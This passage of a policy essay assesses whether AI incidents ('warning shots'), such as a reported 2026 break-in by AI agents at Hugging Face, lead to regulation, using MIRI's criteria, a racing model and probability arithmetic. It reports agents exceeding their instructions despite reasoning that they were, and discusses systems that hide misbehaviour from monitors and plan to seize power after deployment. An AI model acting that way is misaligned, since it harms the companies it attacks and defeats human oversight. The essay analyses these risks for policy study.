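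Some of the usual opponents of regulation were calling for it. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all supported slowing the pace of frontier AI. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry ask for oversight in this way. But supporting regulation in general is easier than supporting a specific audit with a specific penalty, and AP reports that nobody knows how much oversight the companies would accept.

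Congress also had other work and little time. When reporters asked senators about AI legislation in September, Scott listed Congress's unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." He said this almost two months after OpenAI's admission, which suggests the break-in had not been such a moment for the Senate.

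### The EU, Britain, China and Australia

The European Union had the most advanced rules before the Hugging Face break-in and still does. It reached the stage of binding mandates on a timetable unrelated to the break-in, and it is too early to call its enforcement durable.

California, New York and Illinois have also passed binding mandates, although New York's is not yet in force.

Britain is still at the stage of institutional engagement. On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government's update on AI policy had listed no bill on frontier AI. Australia, which has opened an inquiry, is at the same stage.

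On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US government announced that the United States and China had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be useful if an agent from one country attacked systems in the other, much as the US-Soviet hotline was after the Cuban missile crisis, but it does not oblige either government to control its own developers. China's binding rules on generative AI predate the break-in by three years.

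### The November elections and the end of the session

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

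These figures do not show that voters were reacting to the break-ins. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity and water use. Someone who voted against a data centre next to a school may have no opinion about agents that escape from tests. In a somewhat more relevant AP-NORC poll from September, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but they could have been thinking about jobs or fake images.

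The new Democratic majorities can hold hearings and demand documents, but they would need Republican votes to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which the minority can use to delay a vote, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The kill switch and liability bills both have Republican sponsors, but that support might not survive a veto threat.

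In November, Democrats and Republicans in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It plans to respond quickly to AI incidents, find out what caused them and advise Congress on what to do. The caucus cannot subpoena companies, but it makes a group in Congress responsible for following these incidents, and Birkland's work on disasters suggests that this is important. Democratic leaders have not decided whether to create a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs oppose one because it would take work away from their own committees.

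Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. He gained influence on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, but in late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Much of Congress's attention had moved to a scandal over sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Those limits might slow a rival's AI development but would not stop an American company's agents from escaping a test.

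By 4 December lawmakers had not agreed on what to put in a federal law or whether it should override state laws. The federal response to the break-ins had therefore produced only non-binding commitments, although Congress was still working on binding rules. If the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act do not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

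## The argument that a warning shot will bring rules in time

By early December 2026 the Hugging Face break-in had not led to a federal law, but five months is a short time for Congress, and a later incident might do more. Many people who worry about AI have counted on an incident prompting legislation. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a forum post by someone who has become less sure, describes the assumption: "We'll have some sort of warning shot and politicians will wake up." The politicians would then pass safety laws that reduced the risk before it was too late.

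The argument needs six premises:

- An alarming incident will happen before any catastrophe.
- Enough time will remain afterwards to make rules.
- People with influence will read the incident as a sign of a general danger.
- Their response will restrain AI development rather than speed it up.
- The resulting rules will address the real hazard.
- The rules will last.

Each of these sounds reasonable, but a person could be right about five of them and still be wrong to expect adequate rules.

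### Whether an incident will come first

In July 2026, a developer's AI agents broke into another company's servers. Nobody was hurt, and the developer admitted it. The incident largely settled the question of whether there would be any warning at all, but it may not have been enough to bring binding rules, so it matters whether clearer warnings will follow as AI systems improve.

Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots as AI systems become more capable. A more capable system can better predict what its operators are looking for and which attempts at misbehavior they would catch, so it will make fewer attempts that get caught, whether or not anyone has fixed its aims. Developers may mistake this decline for progress. They might even conclude that earlier systems misbehaved because they were stupid and that greater intelligence had solved the problem.

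In a footnote, Carlsmith raises a worse possibility. A system has to understand its situation fairly well to see why money or computing power would help it, and much the same understanding would let it see what would happen if somebody noticed it trying to get them. If systems come to see both at the same time, they are unlikely to practise where they could be caught, so the period of open, clumsy attempts could be very short, or might never happen, even if AI in general improves gradually.

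The July agents are some evidence against this worst case. They were capable enough to break into a company, and some reasoned that they were probably exceeding their instructions, but they went ahead and left records of their reasoning. Carlsmith also allows that people may get better at detecting bad behaviour. His argument applies only to systems that hide aims of their own. An obedient model used by criminals has no reason to wait for a better moment, so misuse incidents should continue as long as criminals make mistakes.

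### Whether enough time will remain

People who think a warning shot will bring rules in time usually expect AI to improve gradually. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the danger is real, people should notice the danger well before it becomes catastrophic. They would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in horrible and confusing ways.

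Governments can also act quickly sometimes. Trading pauses came five weeks after the flash crash, and the order against Claude Fable 5 came three days after the model's release. But these were narrow measures that used existing powers. The American law on reporting cyberattacks will have taken almost five years to have any effect, and it only requires companies to provide information.

The more convincing incidents may also come later. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one contributor says adequate evidence would be something like a model caught subverting security measures in a way that makes sense only if it is misaligned and trying to escape. The contributor adds that by the time a model could do this, models might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way. Carlsmith would prefer warnings to come early, when systems are easier to control, but he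 points out that some of the most worrying behaviour, such as acting well in tests while planning to seize power after release, requires a fairly sophisticated system. Early warnings will therefore tend to be about milder behaviour.

Extra time doesn't help if people fail to use it, and Carlsmith gives climate change as an example. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and scientists were approaching a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace.

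### Whether people will see a general danger

There is a good case that warning shots will bring rules in time, because several developers reported similar break-ins in the same summer and OpenAI called its own incident a warning shot. One reason for doubt, given in the forum post on epistemological collapse, is that political groups now get their news from feeds chosen by algorithms. The same break-in could be described as a narrow escape in one feed and a publicity stunt in another. In experiments on near misses, people who escaped harm also often felt safer afterwards.

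People can also get used to warnings. If Anyone Builds It calls this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious. It predicts that when AI systems try to escape a little harder or more competently, people will treat it as old news. It also argues that there may never be an unmistakable sign on the way to superintelligence, because an AI that is a tenth of the way there does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

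Still, the whole public does not have to agree. A regulator with the power to act can respond to a technical report that few voters have read, and senators from both parties introduced the liability bill in October. Public disagreement is a bigger obstacle to an expensive new law, which needs many votes.

### MIRI's eight criteria

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. In 2026 it published a framework for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. The event would have to meet eight criteria:

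- **Likely:** it is plausible, given what people know now.
- **Timely:** it happens early enough for people to prevent the larger danger.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** it happens quickly enough for people to experience it as a single moment.
- **Unexpected:** it is well outside what the audience had thought plausible.
- **Attribution:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
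- **Backlash:** it turns them against further AI development.
- **Response availability:** a well-developed policy already exists, with advocates in a position to promote it.

MIRI graded several kinds of event as a pass, a fail or uncertain on every criterion except the last. That criterion depends more on preparation than on the event. The table gives the main reasons for the grades.

| Kind of event | In its favour | Against it |
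|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Shocking, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; AI would help to fight it; governments might be too busy to regulate |
| AI in military command | Already in use | Largely secret and gradual; gives armies an advantage |
| Armed robots in war or policing | Frightening images | Gradual; people may blame the manufacturer or the police; robots can spare soldiers' lives |
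| Much better software for drones | Could alarm security officials | May look like normal progress; governments may respond by investing in AI |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Disrupts daily life; AI's part may be easy to detect | People already expect such attacks; they may buy AI for defence |

Pandemics make surprisingly poor warning shots, given how often people imagine one as the event that would change everything. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and even if they could trace a virus to a laboratory, they might not be able to tell from the virus whether a model had helped to design it. An AI company could search its records, but it might not have kept a dangerous conversation that its safeguards failed to recognise. The attacker could also have split the work between several accounts and models.

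AI has entered military command too gradually to shock anyone. The US military began developing its Maven system in 2017, and about 80,000 people now use it. Image recognition made choosing targets ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. Officers who have seen this are more likely to want better AI than to want less of it.

How well people remember a cyberattack seems to depend more on visible disruption than on technical skill. A 2015 attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security world. The attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but Americans remember the queues for petrol.

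MIRI did not grade AI systems that escape by themselves, leaving them for later work. The Hugging Face break-in gets mixed results on MIRI's criteria. It was sudden, OpenAI accepted responsibility within days, and members of Congress already had draft bills. But the damage was mostly invisible to the public, and the backlash was uneven, since several companies supported slowing down while some senators worried more about falling behind China.

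The grades depend on what MIRI wants a warning shot to achieve. Its staff have in mind an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI but leave current, safe applications available, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An attack that led only to better-protected power stations would fail by that standard. The physicist Steven Koonin would count it as a success, because he wants governments to invest in defences. He thinks they cannot stop capable AI from being developed (*Regulating AI Development*, Hoover Institution, 2026). Someone who wanted only compulsory incident reports could accept all of MIRI's evidence and still be fairly hopeful about warning shots.

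### Restraint or acceleration

People who doubt that a disaster would restrain AI often cite COVID-19. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argues that even after the pandemic, governments did far less than was needed to prevent a worse one. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Few laboratories do the dangerous kind, and according to the page it has almost no benefit, so a ban should have required little sacrifice. Even an unproven suspicion that such work had started the pandemic might have prompted a ban. In August 2025 the research was continuing largely without restriction worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

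*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a forum post from 2022, rejects this comparison as "trying too hard to be edgy". The cases differ in at least one important way, because nobody could show that a laboratory had caused COVID-19, whereas an AI disaster might have a named developer and a set of logs. In another forum debate, one participant considered an event that was unmistakably caused by AI and killed at least a million people in or near rich countries. The participant put the chance that nearly all dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month at more than 75 per cent, and for at least a year at more than 50 per cent. But such an event would itself be a catastrophe by almost any standard.

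How much people already depend on a technology may matter more than how much they worry about it. Some countries heavily restricted genetically modified crops, although public concern about them was arguably weaker than concern about climate change. The crops were new, so governments could limit them at little immediate economic cost, while replacing fossil fuels means rebuilding much of the economy. AI is becoming less like the crops and more like fossil fuels in this respect, so the same incident would probably lead to less restraint in 2030 than in 2023.

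A shock can also speed up a technology or loosen the rules on it. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States spent much more on rockets and science. Mass shootings led some American states to loosen their gun laws.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a study of 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. When asked to imagine 100,000 deaths, the sceptics raised their estimate of the danger slightly, while the participants who were already worried lowered theirs, apparently because they expected society to respond. A later survey about a different kind of warning shot did not find the same drop. Both groups were small, so this is weak evidence about how governments would behave, but it shows that some of the people most afraid of AI expect a disaster to help.

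### Why a worse disaster may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a mathematical reason to expect little restraint. It imagines two developers, each of whom can deploy AGI first and become the leader or let the other do so and become the follower. The model has five quantities:

- V is the value of a working AGI.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
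- S is the follower's share of V.
- D is the loss that each developer suffers in a catastrophe.
- I is what the leader pays to deploy.

The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain (1 − π)D, the expected loss from a catastrophe. Subtracting one line from the other removes it, so going first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

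As an invented example, suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0, and let π be 0.8, I be 8, D be 100 and V be 20. The leader expects 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, and the follower expects −20. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a developer who expects the other to deploy loses less by going first. Now suppose a warning shot convinces everyone that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, which raises D to 200. The leader then expects −32 and the follower −40, so going first is still better by 8.

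With these numbers, a developer wants to lead once V is above 10 but expects to break even only when V reaches 35. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". When D doubles, the upper limit rises from 35 to 60 and the lower limit stays at 10, so a developer would deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of V.

The result depends most on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other deploys an equally risky system anyway. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, each developer would compare −12 with zero and wait, and a larger D would make deploying even less attractive. The paper describes a RAND model of this kind, in which two countries decide whether to race before the race has begun. Both can hold back, and neither has a reason to start racing if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. A warning shot could therefore help a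 lot if it came before developers were committed to racing, or if it persuaded each that the other would stop.

The paper also assumes that a catastrophe would hurt both developers equally. If the leader's own country would suffer most, part of D would stay in the comparison and discourage the leader. Its assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is also open to doubt. Several AI companies already sell similar models, although the paper is about a future system that would give its owner overwhelming power.

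Warning shots can make the race worse if each developer thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a developer believes its own AGI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.6, with D still at 100. Even if the AGI were worth nothing, this developer would expect −28 from leading and −40 from following, so it would deploy its AGI to prevent the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Doubling D strengthens that reason, so an incident that frightened both developers would make both hurry.

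The paper treats a warning shot as evidence about D, the size of a catastrophe, but an incident such as the one at Hugging Face gives more information about π, the chance that a system is safe. In the model, a lower π slows the race a little. If both developers lower their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.4, the value of AGI at which going first is worthwhile rises from 10 to 20, because an AGI that fails brings its developer no benefit.

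Carlsmith warns in general that such models are far removed from the messy details of real politics. Drug companies also gain by being first, yet they have not all abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, but only for a few weeks, which is weak evidence of what either would do if it believed it was close to winning.

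### When liability changes the race

A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. In the invented example, a liability of 100 would raise the value at which going first becomes worthwhile from 10 to 35. A liability of 200, or twice D, would raise it to 60, the point at which the two developers together expect to break even. It is twice D because each developer loses D in a catastrophe, and the leader would otherwise ignore the other's loss.

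Nobody could collect the money after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the paper proposes that developers deposit it beforehand, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This does not quite match the formula, which charges the developer only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but a penalty for skipping certification would also fall only on the leader.

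No company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments, and they make more sense for disasters that people would survive. A developer who expected to gain overwhelming power might give up the deposit, so the paper also suggests sharing the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 42 per cent of V would have the same effect as a liability of 200.

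Liability could make the warning-shot argument hold even in this model, if legislators impose it after the incident. The bill Hawley and Murphy introduced after the break-ins is a small step toward liability. But a law that reached only American developers would do little about a race with China, and neither developer in the model can make such a law by itself.

### Whether the rules will fit the danger and last

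Rules made after an incident sometimes fit the problem well. The 1938 medicines law, for example, required the safety test that nobody had done on the sulfanilamide mixture. A good fit is more likely when investigators have good access to the evidence, because they can find the causes before legislators choose a remedy.

*If Anyone Builds It* objects that an AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a fairly weak system, so the lesson may not apply to a much stronger one. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to notice it, and that the answer is a smarter model. The page concludes that if people did respond by stopping the race to superintelligence, they would probably do so because they were already worried about superintelligence.

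Legislators can, however, write rules that cover more than the incident that prompted them. A rule that developers must be able to shut down their systems would be useful after a weak system fails, and it would also apply to stronger systems, although it might not be enough for them.

Koonin thinks the harder problem is checking whether anyone obeys. Inspectors can look for uranium and the large factories that enrich it, but model weights are files that can be copied in seconds, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks from the outside like one forecasting the weather. He gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters running on rented computers. His point is fair for small models, but frontier developers still need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are harder to hide. Koonin accepts narrow agreements where compliance can be checked. For instance, companies that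 make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and he thinks governments might agree on similar limits for AI designed to develop biological weapons.

He also doubts that strict limits on AI development would last. Countries abandon agreements when keeping them means giving up too much, and an advantage in AI is also a military advantage. Governments would face pressure at home too. Few people lobby for nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers and software developers would all lose something if AI stopped improving, and he thinks no government could resist them indefinitely.

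His argument is strongest against a long halt of the kind MIRI wants. The 1938 requirement to test medicines has lasted almost ninety years, although patients and drug companies have reasons to want new drugs sooner. The requirement delays products without forbidding them, and companies have built their businesses around it. A duty to test AI models before release might last for similar reasons if it survived the first few years.

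### The danger of rules made in alarm

A warning shot can lead to bad rules that last, though people who make this argument treat lasting rules as a good outcome. Critics of American nuclear regulation say this happened after Three Mile Island. In their account, new safety demands made reactors slower and more expensive to build, and changes during construction forced companies to redo finished work, so the country burned more coal than it otherwise would have. Air pollution from coal kills people every year, while the accident released very little radiation. If the critics are right, rules meant to protect the public may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

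Electricity companies had already been cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the accident, when demand grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing was expensive, so it is hard to say how many plants the new rules prevented. Some of the changes, such as better training for operators, addressed exactly what had gone wrong. But the critics are right that people making rules in alarm notice the accident much more easily than the harm from doing without a technology.

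AI rules could go wrong in the same way. A limit that delayed a useful medical model by two years might cause deaths that nobody would connect to it. Koonin warns that even a simple duty to keep safety records can turn into "compliance theater", in which companies produce documents that make nobody safer. Large developers can afford this paperwork more easily than small ones, so they might come to defend the rule because it keeps competitors out. He also thinks that rules that slow Western developers but not others would let less open and accountable countries take the lead.

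Legislators can still respond to an incident with an emergency rule that has an expiry date, so that officials have to justify it again once they know more. The FRONTIER Act would do this for orders suspending a model. But an expiry date also helps companies that want to wait until the public loses interest. A sensible compromise might be to let the restrictions expire but keep the duties to report incidents and preserve evidence, which are less burdensome and would help people judge whether the restrictions had worked.

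### What six likely premises add up to

People who find each of the six premises likely can easily overestimate the chance that all of them are true. If, for illustration, the premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, that chance is about 0.26. At 0.9 each, it is about 0.53.

The premises are probably not independent, though. A government that investigates an incident well is also more likely to write a rule that fits and to keep enforcing it. If the premises tended to be true or false together, the chance that all six are true could be much higher than 0.26, up to a maximum of 0.8. But some premises also make others less likely. An incident bad enough to convince everyone may come when little time is left, and a rule strict enough to restrain developers gives them more reason to seek its repeal. In the worst case, the chance that all six are true could be zero, even if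 each has a probability of 0.8.

There may also be more than one warning shot. If three incidents each had about a 0.26 chance of leading to adequate and lasting rules, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.60. This is a serious reply to the claim that the argument has failed because one incident led nowhere.

But repeated chances are not independent either. If Congress fails to act on one incident because the parties disagree about state laws, the same disagreement may block the next bill. In the extreme case, where either every incident fails for the same reason or none fails, the chance of at least one success in three incidents stays at 0.26. People may also pay less attention each time. On the other hand, an incident that produces no law can leave behind a draft bill or a group of experts, as Three Mile Island left an inspection system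 that other countries copied after Chernobyl. If the chances rose from 0.26 to 0.4 and then to 0.5 as people learned, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.78.

Legislators can also act without an incident, as they did in California and the European Union. So even a reliable estimate of the chance that a warning shot will bring rules in time would not equal the overall chance of getting adequate AI rules.
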